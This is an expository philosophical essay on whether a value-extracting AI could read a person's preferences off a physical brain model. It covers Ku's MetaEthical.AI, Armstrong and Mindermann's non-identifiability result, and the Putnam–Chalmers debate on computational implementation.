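# Attributing a decision algorithm to a brain in order to extract its values

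## What it means to say that a brain runs a decision algorithm

Some researchers propose choosing an artificial intelligence's goals by starting with a physical model of a human brain, finding the algorithm by which the brain makes decisions, and inferring the person's values from that algorithm. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a detailed proposal of this kind, a goal for AI systems written as program code with philosophical commentary. Philosophers dispute the step of finding the algorithm, because one can match many different algorithms to the same physical system.

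Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the post that introduced the project, assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. These assumptions remove the practical obstacles of neuroscience but leave a philosophical one. Someone who had such a model of a woman's brain, with every cell and every rule by which one state leads to the next, would still have to work out which facts in the model show what she values.

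Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) open *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with much the same situation. They imagine researchers who can record neural activity at any level of detail and intervene on it with limitless precision, and they ask what work would remain before anyone could explain thought and behaviour. The many authors they cite say a great deal would remain, because good explanations of intelligent behaviour usually sit at a higher level than cells and describe computations over internal representations. The problem is worse for someone looking for values. An account of behaviour in terms of cells may be clumsy but still explains something, whereas a catalogue of cells contains no values until someone interprets it.

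### Why behaviour is not enough

Economists infer preferences from choices, but the woman's choices alone would not reveal what she wants, even if we used unlimited computation to work out what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for which action to take in each situation, and it contains all of the agent's good sense and biases. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly then has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects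 them. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π no matter which reward function it receives. So if a woman plays chess every evening, her behavior is consistent with her loving chess and planning well, but also with her detesting chess and planning so badly that she ends up at the board every night.

The ambiguity matters for an AI meant to serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. It concerns regret, the gap between the best attainable score and the score a policy earns. For any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible in that environment. Observation cannot rule out that function, because every reward function fits the woman's behaviour. The usual remedy is to assume that people choose optimally, perhaps with some random noise. But human errors are often systematic,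 and an observer who makes this assumption will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

Ku therefore looks inside the brain. If the woman really detests chess, something in her brain should register the dislike and something else should override it, and a causal model of her brain would contain both. Ku explained to a commenter that a decision algorithm describes the brain at a higher level, in terms of credences and preferences, while the physical model has only "bare causal states".

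Ku also wants the algorithm in order to define values. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* takes a person's values to be the ones her own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, without unrelated distortions along the way. These decisions include higher-order ones about what to value or how to decide. Ku's specification therefore depends on the standard by which a smoker would, on reflection, exclude her craving from her values. Her purchases show the craving but are poor evidence of that standard.

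### Mappings, implementation and decision algorithms

A *physical state* is the condition of a system at a moment, as physics or neuroscience describes it. A pocket calculator's physical state includes the voltage at every transistor and the temperature of its case. An *algorithm* is a procedure that leads from inputs to an output by definite steps, such as long addition. Geiger and colleagues don't define the term more sharply. They give clear examples, such as Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks, and require only that an algorithm can be understood causally, as a set of variables with a mechanism that fixes the value of each. Long addition is the same algorithm on paper and in a chip, so we need an account of what makes a particular physical system count as running it.

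A *mapping* is a rule that assigns states of the physical system to states of the algorithm. The calculator's designer counts a voltage above some threshold as 1 and a lower voltage as 0, reads groups of these as digits, and ignores the warmth of the case. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an algorithm it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* credits the earliest influential account of this relation to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On that account, a system implements a computation if there is a mapping under which any physical state that maps to a computational state s1 is followed by one that maps to the successor of s1. Letting the physics run and then translating therefore gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Ku's outline includes a requirement of the same form, relating brain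 states to the states of a decision algorithm.

Mappings are easy to find, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence when its output is fed back as its input. On the simple account, the rock therefore implements a NOT gate, though nobody would call it a computer. Putnam generalizes the problem, arguing that every system implements every automaton.

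A *decision algorithm* is an algorithm whose variables include something like beliefs and preferences and whose output is a choice. A thermostat is perhaps the simplest candidate. It has a state that varies with the room's temperature, a setting, and an output that turns the heating on or off. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Its setting functions roughly as a preference.

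For people, we want finer quantities. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.3 in rain and assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with her hands free, 8 to a walk with an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

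McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to a computer program even when one has the full listing and so knows completely how it works. The program's current state may be hard to observe, and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs and goals can yield general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would yield, and these beliefs and goals can be easier to understand than the listing. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging, and they may be the best way to express how one program differs from another. McCarthy remarked that all six reasons concern limits on what we can find out and use.

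Most of these reasons no longer apply to someone in the position Ku imagines. With a complete model and unlimited computation, they can predict the woman's every movement without attributing any beliefs or desires to her, and she has no designer whose intentions they could recover. They still need to talk about preferences, because preferences are what they are looking for, but their ascriptions have to meet a different standard. If we ascribe beliefs and goals only because it makes prediction convenient, we can accept two equally convenient ascriptions, but an AI that is going to act on someone's preferences has to choose between them.

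### The forager and its two readings

An invented animal, a forager, illustrates how hard the choice can be. Its food always lies either to its left or to its right. Its sensor s is 1 if the food is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. It has an internal state b that copies s, and a second internal state d, which is also 0 or 1. It moves right when b equals d and left otherwise. This rule is XNOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 only when its two inputs match. Geiger and colleagues build their first example of a computational model from three such gates.

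On the natural reading, b is the animal's belief about where the food is (1 for right, 0 for left) and d is its attitude to food (1 for wanting it, 0 for wanting to avoid it). The reversed reading flips both labels, so b = 1 means the animal believes the food is on the left, and d = 1 means it wants to avoid food.

| b | d | Movement | Natural reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | believes food is on the right, wants it | believes food is on the left, wants to avoid it |
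| 0 | 1 | left | believes food is on the left, wants it | believes food is on the right, wants to avoid it |
| 1 | 0 | left | believes food is on the right, wants to avoid it | believes food is on the left, wants it |
| 0 | 0 | right | believes food is on the left, wants to avoid it | believes food is on the right, wants it |

In every row, and on both readings, the animal moves as a sensible animal with those beliefs and wishes would. This is because 1 − b equals 1 − d exactly when b equals d, so flipping both inputs leaves the output unchanged. The readings differ in whether the beliefs are true. Since b copies the sensor, the animal is always right about where the food is on the natural reading and always wrong on the reversed one. If d stays at 1, the forager walks to the food every time, so it always gets what it wants on the natural reading and never does on the reversed one. A benefactor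 who accepted the natural reading would therefore put out more food, while one who accepted the reversed reading would take the food away.

Experiments on the animal's internal states can rule out some rival interpretations. One is Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial planner, on which the animal walks towards food by fixed habit, whatever it wants. Changing d would make no difference to such an animal's movements, but it changes the forager's, so the experimenter can reject the trivial planner. She can't rule out the reversed reading this way, because it predicts the same movements as the natural reading. If she sets d to 0, the forager turns away from its food. On the natural reading she has replaced an appetite with an aversion, and on the reversed reading she has replaced an aversion with an appetite. If she holds b at 0 while the food is on the right, she has planted a false belief on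 the natural reading and corrected one on the reversed reading.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version of the reversal. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R, that is, −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce exactly the same behaviour, with opposite values attributed to the agent. In the forager, one minus sign comes from the flipped d and the other from the false belief, which belongs to the planner because a planner in their sense covers everything between reward and action, including mistaken beliefs.

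A preference for simple hypotheses does not rule out the reversed pair, because a pair and its reversal are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and a double negation adds very little to a program. Some absurd pairs are also among the shortest of all those that fit. One gives the agent no preferences and a planner that simply contains its behaviour. In another, the agent wants, at each moment, exactly the action it takes. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could rig a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. They also offer only qualitative arguments that a sensible account of a human being is long. The result about the reversed pair does not depend on those arguments and requires only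 a language in which negation adds little to a program's length.

Their theorems do concern an observer who knows only the policy, whereas Ku's observer also knows the causal structure of the brain. The forager example suggests that this extra knowledge rules out some readings but leaves more than one. Most people will still feel that the reversed reading is silly, and they are probably right, but the reason is not obvious. Preferring readings on which the animal chooses sensibly doesn't help, because it does so on both. One could require that beliefs be mostly true. McCarthy proposed a looser test, that a good assignment of beliefs to a machine agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. The natural reading passes easily, but the test relies on our ideas, which are not part of the physical model. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that people who agree about one another's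 preferences must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation.

The forager raises a dozen questions, in this order:

1. Does its circuit run the XNOR rule in any stronger sense than the rock runs 0101?
2. Do conditions on causes, and on what the circuit would have done from other states, remove the spurious mappings?
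3. How do attributions of this kind fare in artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect and alter every part?
4. Can a preference for simple mappings, together with one for rational agents, single out one reading, as Ku intends?
5. Can one find out whether a given program is running by varying its output?
6. Are b and d single cells, large groups of cells, or something coarser still?
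7. What if b copies s only most of the time, or a second forager follows the same rule with different wiring?
8. When the animal goes left and the rule has it going right, has it made a mistake, or was that never its rule?
9. Do the sensor and the stomach belong to the system that decides?
10. What makes b a state about food, and not about the sensor?
11. Do the animal's values lie in the present setting of d, or in the process of learning that set it?
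12. If one skull holds two such circuits that pull in different directions, whose values should one extract?

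## Putnam's argument that every system implements every automaton

Putnam, who had earlier helped to develop the view that the mind is computational, offered a proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open system implements every automaton of a certain simple kind. The proof would apply to the rock that runs 0101 as it warms in the sun even if the rock's temperature did not change. If Putnam was right, saying that a brain runs a particular algorithm does little to distinguish it from a rock.

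The proof relies on what Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, calls the *simple mapping account* of implementation. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping under which its physical transitions match the computational ones. The mapping can group physical states in any way and be arbitrarily complicated.

Schweizer considers this a merit. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't specify what machines are made of, so an account that adds nothing to the theory can apply to anything. A human, a Martian and a robot could all run the same cognitive algorithm on hardware that has nothing else in common. Critics of the computational view of the mind think this freedom ruins the view, because without limits on mappings, nearly every system can be mapped to nearly every algorithm. An argument that a given account of implementation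 has this consequence is called a *triviality argument*.

### The rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam's proof concerns the *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. In the basic case the machine takes no input, so each state is always followed by the same state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof at length and criticizes it in detail.

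Putnam first assumes that an ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state is the system's complete physical condition. Electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every such system, so its state always differs slightly from every earlier one. Chalmers accepts this premise, although he notes that signals from several sources might cancel out. A proof that covered only systems that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

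Putnam then takes a system such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divides the period into one-minute intervals. The total states the rock passes through in the first minute form a region, s1, those of the second minute form s2, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, the regions do not overlap. If the rock's state halfway through the first minute recurred a minute later, it would belong to both s1 and s2, and might need two labels at once.

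Next he defines two states by joining regions with "or" (disjunction). The rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through ABABABA in seven minutes. An automaton that alternates between A and B goes through the same sequence, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements that automaton.

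A different grouping gives a different automaton. The table shows two more, one that cycles through three states and one that leaves its first state and then stays in the next.

| Minute beginning | Region | Two-state cycle | Three-state cycle | Machine that settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C | B |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B | B |
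| 12:05 | s6 | B | C | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A | B |

The rock does the same thing in all three columns. To make it implement any other automaton that takes no input, we run the automaton on paper for seven steps, write its states beside the seven regions, and join the regions labeled with the same state. The same method would work on another rock or on a brain.

Ordinary physical states are disjunctions too, so being a disjunction does not stop a from being a real state. A temperature of 20 degrees, for example, covers an enormous number of arrangements of molecules. Chalmers says that rejecting a because its conditions are unrelated would require an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that there is a suitable one. Putnam's states also do not change with the time of day, although some people read him that way. He uses the clock to pick out the regions, and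 each region is then a fixed set of physical conditions.

Putnam also claims that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He argues that a being with unlimited mathematical ability, who knew the rock's state and everything acting on it throughout the period, could work out what the rock would do next. Chalmers replies that this argument covers only the run that took place. But he also shows that any system containing a clock and a dial avoids this objection for automata without input.

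Even if Putnam's proof is sound, his labels don't help us predict what the rock will do. Suppose that at 12:07 we want to know which letter the rock's next total state will get. The labelling covers only states the rock has already been in, so we have to work out the next letter from the automaton and then attach it to whatever the rock does. With the forager, by contrast, if we decide on Monday that a certain voltage in b counts as 1, that decision still settles on Friday whether b is 1. A mapping that covers new cases in this way can turn out to be wrong, while Putnam's cannot, because it assigns each label only after the state has occurred.

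### Searle's wall and Hinckfuss's pail

Ian Hinckfuss had made a suggestion similar to Putnam's argument in a discussion in 1978, when he proposed that a pail of water might do what a mind does. So much goes on among the molecules of a pail of water standing in the sun that some of it might match the steps of a human being's program for a short time. Such a match would happen by luck. Hinckfuss's suggestion does not include a method for finding the match, and it does not obviously apply to a system in which little happens.

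John Searle made a stronger claim in 1990, when he wrote that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. WordStar is far more complex than a machine that alternates between A and B, and less happens in a wall than in a pail in the sun. Searle gave no proof of his claim, as Schweizer points out, but Jack Copeland later supplied one.

Copeland observed that the result is essentially the same as an objection the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world, and Newman answered that any collection with enough members can be given any structure. In the same way, if the wall has enough configurations, we can pair them with WordStar's states one by one, and count one configuration as the successor of another whenever WordStar's rules connect the states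 they are paired with.

Putnam's argument therefore reaches a narrower conclusion than Searle's, but with better support. It covers only automata without input, and it requires the rock to pass through the labelled states in the order the automaton prescribes. Hinckfuss's argument is the most modest. Even Putnam's narrow result is a problem for anyone hoping to read values from a brain, however, so the differences between the arguments matter less for that purpose.

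### What follows for someone's values

The walker decided that an umbrella was worth carrying when her credence in rain was 0.3. We can write her decision as an automaton with three states. In the first she has her credences and utilities, in the second she has compared the expected utilities of her two options, and in the third she has chosen the umbrella. If we label the rock's first three regions with these states, then by Putnam's argument the rock implements the same automaton between 12:00 and 12:03, and so also decides to take an umbrella.

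The rock also decides to leave the umbrella at home. A second walker with the same credence could love getting soaked, and assign 10 to that, 1 to a walk with an umbrella and 0 to a dry walk without one. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 3 to her and taking it is worth 1. The rock runs her algorithm during the same three minutes. The first walker's brain also runs the second walker's algorithm, since it too never repeats a total state, and it would do so even if the first walker were asleep for those minutes.

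An AI told to serve the utility function of the algorithm this brain runs would therefore have no usable instruction, because every utility function that can be written into such an automaton would fit the description. If the instruction covered every system that runs a decision algorithm, the rock would have as strong a claim as the woman. Ku's approach can exclude the rock because it starts from a model in which the adult brains are already identified, but it can't exclude the rival algorithms in a single brain.

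The obvious repair is to require real inputs and outputs, so that "takes the umbrella" must correspond to her hand closing on the umbrella. Putnam accepts that this blocks his general result, because a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs. He claims instead that every system with the right relations between input and output implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside it.

Chalmers gives the example of two machines that have the same inputs and outputs. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime, then outputs zero in either case. On Putnam's reasoning, a simple device that implements the first also implements the second. Putnam concluded that functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right internal organization, would collapse into behaviourism, the view that only dispositions to behave matter.

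The collapse would remove Ku's reason for looking inside the brain. Consider three algorithms that all lead the woman to take her umbrella under the same sky:

- She has her original utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.
- She has utilities of −10, −8 and 0, and picks the option with the lowest. Leaving the umbrella is worth −7 and taking it is worth −8, so she takes it.
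- She has no utilities at all, and takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs describe an observer who cannot choose among the sensible pair, the reversed pair and the agent without preferences because she sees only the policy. If Putnam's reasoning is correct, a second observer with a perfect model of the brain could not choose among them either, since the brain implements all three.

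Whatever the woman does tomorrow, her brain will turn out to have been running an algorithm that leads to it, so we could never be wrong about her past. But the claim that she runs one of these algorithms wouldn't help us predict what she will do, because she also runs its rivals. Most philosophers who have responded to Putnam and Searle conclude that the simple mapping account is too weak and look for further conditions, though some accept the account and say that it does no harm.

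### Schweizer's reply: implementation does not explain minds

Schweizer thinks that the triviality argument against computational theories of mind has a hidden premise. Suppose scientists find that the human mind depends on a particular computational architecture, and that the molecules in Hinckfuss's pail can be mapped to the same architecture. The pail has no mind, but this produces a contradiction only if we add that anything that implements the right architecture thereby has a mind. Chalmers calls this premise the *computational sufficiency thesis*. Most defenders of computational theories keep the thesis and deny that the pail really implements anything, whereas Schweizer drops the thesis and accepts that the pail implements any computation it can be mapped to.

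He points out that other sciences do without such theses. Geologists have no simple condition for when a mass of rock counts as a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for when a mass of cells counts as a brain. Both use categories that suit their purposes and settle borderline cases by convention. Explanation begins with something that needs explaining, and a pail of water doesn't hold conversations or make plans. The computational theorist can therefore accept that the pail implements the architecture of a human mind without this affecting their explanations.

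Schweizer proposes constraints that belong to a particular explanatory project, rather than a stricter account of implementation. Someone who models a vending machine as an automaton wants the inputs to be coins and the outputs to be cans of cola, and will reject a mapping on which the outputs are flasks of vodka. The internal states must correspond to stages in the mechanism that leads from the coin to the can. Someone who models a brain has to respect what neuroscience has found about its causal structure, and can't use cosmic rays or electron spin to make the mapping work. The mapping must also yield predictions, so that when the algorithm goes into its next state, the brain goes into the corresponding neural state.

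Similarly, we can deny that implementing a decision algorithm is enough to have the values it contains, in which case the rock has no claim on anybody's help. The constraints also help us choose which algorithm to attribute to the woman's brain. If neuroscientists find activity that rises with the chance of rain, and other activity that rises with how much she minds getting wet, and both affect whether she reaches for the umbrella, then a habit of taking it when the sky is grey is a poor account of how she decides.

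The reversed algorithm still satisfies the constraints, because the neural activity that we label 8 can equally be labelled −8, as long as we also relabel the process that picks the highest number as one that picks the lowest. Schweizer says there is no reason to think that the constraints have a unique solution, and gives a similar example. A Turing machine that computes "or" when 1 stands for true and 0 for false computes "and" when we swap their meanings, and he holds that the machine's activity does not settle which it computes.

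This may be harmless for cognitive science, since both readings lead to the same predictions. But an AI serving the woman has to know whether to keep her dry. It could not find out by soaking her and seeing whether she protests, because the reversed algorithm produces the same protests. Schweizer's constraints rest on success in prediction and explanation, and here two candidates succeed equally but imply opposite actions for the AI.

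His proposal also changes who has to supply the constraints. A scientist can rely on judgement and revise a mapping when it stops being useful, but a specification like Ku's has to contain its constraints in advance. Someone has to write them down and defend them, whether we call them part of implementation or part of the project of extracting values.

### Fixing the labels first

The other way to accept Putnam's result is to compare computing with counting. Gottlob Frege noted in the nineteenth century that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting. The pile is fifty-two cards but one pack, and with some ingenuity we could find things to count in it that give almost any number. Counting is still meaningful, because once we ask how many cards there are, fifty-two is the only right answer.

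On this view, implementation is a relation between a physical system, an algorithm and a *labelling scheme*, which groups the physical states into types and assigns each type a value in the algorithm. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If we label 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, the circuit computes "and", and under the opposite labels it computes "or". Putnam's recipe needs a new scheme for each automaton it attributes to the rock. Once we fix a single scheme, whether a system runs a given algorithm is an empirical question, and the answer is usually no.

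This restores much of what Putnam's argument threatened. Under a scheme suited to electronics, a laptop may be running one sorting method and not another, and its method explains why it sorts a list slowly. Rocks have no neurons or spike rates, so a scheme stated in those terms doesn't apply to them. We also have good reasons to choose some schemes over others. Engineers build digital circuits to have two stable voltage levels, so it would make little sense to describe the circuits with a scheme that ignored those levels. For a brain, the scheme should fit what we know about its structure and the behaviour we are trying to explain.

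These reasons do more to determine which states are grouped together than which value each group gets. An engineer can tell from the circuit's design which voltages belong together, but some early computers used the opposite assignment of 1 and 0 and worked well, so convention can settle that choice. The two readings of the forager agree on every grouping and differ only in which state of b and which state of d gets the 1. So whether the animal wants food depends on a part of the labelling that we would ordinarily leave to convenience.

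The comparison with cards is less helpful here as well. "Fifty-two" and "one" are both true because they answer different questions, and the person asking can say which she meant, whereas "she wants to stay dry" and "she wants to get wet" are rival answers to the same question. Even if each is true relative to its own scheme, the AI can act on only one, so it would still need a reason to use one scheme rather than the other. Whoever builds the AI could choose a scheme to suit their purposes, as an engineer does for a circuit, but then what the woman values would depend on the builder's purposes.

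The woman's own views about what she wants don't easily supply the context, although people ordinarily settle such questions in much the same way, by asking the person. A physical model includes her views only as further states of her brain, or as sounds she makes, and these need labels too. We can take the labels from how her neighbours understand her words, but that brings in the kind of shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said people do not get from observation.

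Fixing the labels first offers some protection, because Putnam's recipe works only if we can look at the automaton before we choose the labels. If a rule derived the labels from physical facts and applied in the same way to every brain, no one could choose a labelling to suit the values they hoped to find. But two such rules could each be consistent and still assign opposite values to everyone. One might treat stronger activity in some group of cells as higher utility, while the other treats it as lower utility and assumes that the brain minimizes utility instead of maximizing it.

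## Causal structure as a condition on implementation

Putnam argues that every system implements every automaton. Chalmers thinks the argument fails because it depends on what a rock happened to do between 12:00 and 12:07. He repairs the simple mapping account by adding causal conditions one at a time. After most additions, he looks for a system that meets the new condition but still implements too many automata, and he usually finds one. His final account is therefore far more demanding than the simple one.

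### Transitions that hold in other circumstances

The simple mapping account requires a system's physical transitions to match the computational ones. We can read this match as a description of what happened during one period or as a law. Chalmers requires a law, which he calls a *strong conditional*, under which the system would go into the second state however it came to be in the first. A working calculator satisfies this condition because entering 2 + 2 would bring up a 4 no matter who pressed the keys or when.

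The rock fails the causal condition because its later states depend on its surroundings. Putnam's proof needs outside radiation to keep the rock's states from recurring, and if that radiation had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. Putnam's imaginary mathematician can derive the rock's next state only because Putnam also tells it what will act on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers rules this information out because it comes close to giving away the answer, and he wants the present state and the laws of nature to settle what follows.

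Putnam distrusted such conditions because he thought they relied on a vague idea of how similar possible situations are to each other. Chalmers replies that his condition requires only that state b follow state a in all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in a, so it doesn't involve comparing situations. A regularity that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today would not count as a law of gravity.

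Putnam's rock also fails because it matches only the sequence ABABABA. This is a *trace*, the record of a single run, and many different automata leave the same one. An automaton has a *machine table*, which lists the successor of every state. Suppose the table contains the rows A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. A machine that starts in A will never reach C, but the last two rows are still part of what it is. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover all the automaton's states and the strong conditional to hold for every row, including rows the machine never uses.

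This second requirement matters a great deal for values. The woman with the umbrella has preferences mostly about choices she'll never face, and those preferences lie in rows that never come up in her life.

### A rock with a clock and a dial

These conditions are easier to meet than they look. Chalmers defines a *clock* as a part of a system that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part with many possible states that stays in whichever one it is in. A wristwatch could serve as the clock and marks on a rock as the dial.

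Suppose a rock has a watch taped to it and a pointer that stays where someone leaves it, and an automaton has six states. Three of the states come from the decision of a walker who takes her umbrella, and three from the decision of a walker who loves getting soaked and leaves hers at home.

| Watch | Pointer at 1 | Pointer at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | first walker has her credences and utilities | second walker has her credences and utilities |
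| 12:01 | first walker has compared her options | second walker has compared her options |
| 12:02 and after | first walker has chosen the umbrella | second walker has chosen to leave it |

Every row of this automaton's table now holds as a strong conditional. The watch will go from 12:00 to 12:01 whatever the weather, and if the pointer had been at 2, the rock would have gone through the states of the second walker's decision. Chalmers proves more generally that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. He assigns the automaton's states to successive clock readings, and whenever some states have not come up, he starts again from one of them at the next dial position.

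He blames this result on the automata's lack of input. Without input, an automaton's states form chains that may join and that end in loops, and a clock and a dial together have that much structure. A videotape of someone's life would also go through the right sequence of states, but it would play the same way even in circumstances where she would have acted differently. An automaton with input can respond differently to different circumstances, because its next state depends on its input as well as its present state.

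### Inputs, outputs and a recorder

In an automaton with inputs and outputs, each row of the table specifies the new state and output that result from a particular input in a particular state. The rock with the watch can't implement such a machine, because it goes through the same states whatever anyone does to it.

We also have to decide what counts as an input. In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) distinguishes a weak reading from a strong one. The weak reading requires only a mapping from physical inputs to formal ones. This excludes very little, since a thin layer at the surface of the rock could supply the inputs. The strong reading requires inputs of a particular physical kind, such as key presses for a word processor, and so excludes walls, which do not take key presses.

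Even so, Chalmers finds another trivial implementation. He imagines a system with an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does. For each sequence, we work out on paper which state the automaton would have reached, and label the recorder's corresponding state with it. All the strong conditionals then hold, including those for inputs that never arrive. So any system with the right dependence of output on input, together with a recorder and a dial, implements every automaton with that dependence. For example, if we add a recorder and a dial to the device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, it implements an automaton that first checks whether the number is prime.

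The same would be true of the woman if she carried a video camera and a dial in her pocket. She would at once be maximizing her original utilities, minimizing the reversed ones, and following a habit without any utilities, as long as the three algorithms gave the same action under every sky. If her brain kept a separate trace of everything that reached her senses, she wouldn't need the camera.

Chalmers adds an argument that doesn't involve recorders. By a standard theorem, any two automata that always give the same outputs for the same inputs both implement a common, simpler automaton that gives those outputs too. Suppose a person's mental life arose from the simplest automaton that could produce her behaviour. Then any two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would have the same mental life, and a rule that read values off the simplest automaton would assign them the same values.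 Chalmers concludes that we must either reject this supposition or stop describing minds with automata of this kind.

### States with parts

He prefers to change the automata. The states we have considered so far have no internal structure, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons, each affected by some of the others. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of components, each with several possible values. Its table specifies how each component's new value depends on the old values and the input. The forager is a small example, with input s and state [b, d].

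Chalmers's definition of implementation for these automata is as follows:

- We can divide the physical system into separate regions, one for each component of the list, and map the states of each region to the values of its component. The inputs and outputs have similar mappings.
- For every row of the table, if the regions were in states that map to the old values and the system received the corresponding input, this would cause the regions to go into states that map to the new values, and the system to produce the corresponding output.

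The first condition requires the components to occupy separate regions. Without it, we could define "the first component has value 3" as a long disjunction of total states of the whole system, and any system that implemented an ordinary automaton would also implement the combinatorial one.

The second condition rules out the recorder because it must hold for every combination of values. Suppose a system has three regions and each keeps its own record of the inputs. If we replace the record in the second region, the first still adds to its own record. But the table will almost certainly give a different new value for the first component, since that value depends on the second. Without the proper wiring, each region could get this right only by copying the records of all the others at every step. This would triple the system's size each time, so after a hundred steps its records would be about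 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. With as many components as a brain has, the system would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

Chalmers admits that this system would meet his definition if it could exist, and he thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, or requiring that each part be causally relevant to the result, but he leaves the details to others. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves values from place to place as it runs a program, and we would still say it was running that program.

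### Do trivial implementations survive?

Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because one region can hold several components, as when one space carries radio signals at different frequencies. To show they aren't sufficient, he picks out neighbouring regions in an arbitrary open physical system. Each region is itself an open system, so Putnam's construction applies to each. On the weak reading, whatever crosses their shared borders can then serve as their inputs and outputs, and the regions together seem to implement any combinatorial-state automaton.

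This works well enough for a single run. Sprevak writes that it's not hard to make the transitions hold in other circumstances too, but he doesn't show how, and the recombination argument gives some reason to doubt it. If we changed one region and left its neighbours alone, the neighbours would have to respond as the table requires, and an arbitrary labelling doesn't guarantee that they would. His point that "separate" needs a better definition than "in different places" is harder to answer.

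Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, argues more narrowly that combinatorial-state automata with finitely many states and no input have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers introduced them to avoid. Chalmers had hoped that the structure of these automata would be enough even without inputs, so that a blind, deaf and paralysed person could have a mind by running one. If Brown is right, this case depends on Chalmers's other answer, that the person's visual cortex would still respond if stimulated. A value extractor with a complete model of the brain can also use that answer by treating signals in the optic nerve as inputs.

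Others doubt that unused rows of the table could matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replaces Putnam's universal claim with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a given program on a given input. He concludes that we can't explain feelings and visual experiences functionally. Tim Maudlin had made a similar point, which Chalmers mentions without settling. Cutting a connection that is idle at the moment would make some of the strong conditionals false, but it is hard to believe that it would change the person's experience.

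This thought has some force for experience, which is what concerns Bishop and Maudlin, but much less for preferences. Someone who prefers staying dry to getting wet is disposed to act on that preference if it rains. A brain with all its idle connections cut might feel the same for a second, but it would no longer have that disposition. A method for extracting values therefore needs the idle rows even if Bishop is right about feelings.

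Another defence of Chalmers's conditions relies on counting. Suppose a system has ten distinguishable states and receives one of two inputs at each step. A machine table for ten states has twenty entries, each of which could be any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. The system's causal structure is fixed, so we can choose only how to pair its ten states with the ten formal ones. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this, so the system implements at most that many of the tables, or about one in 28 trillion.

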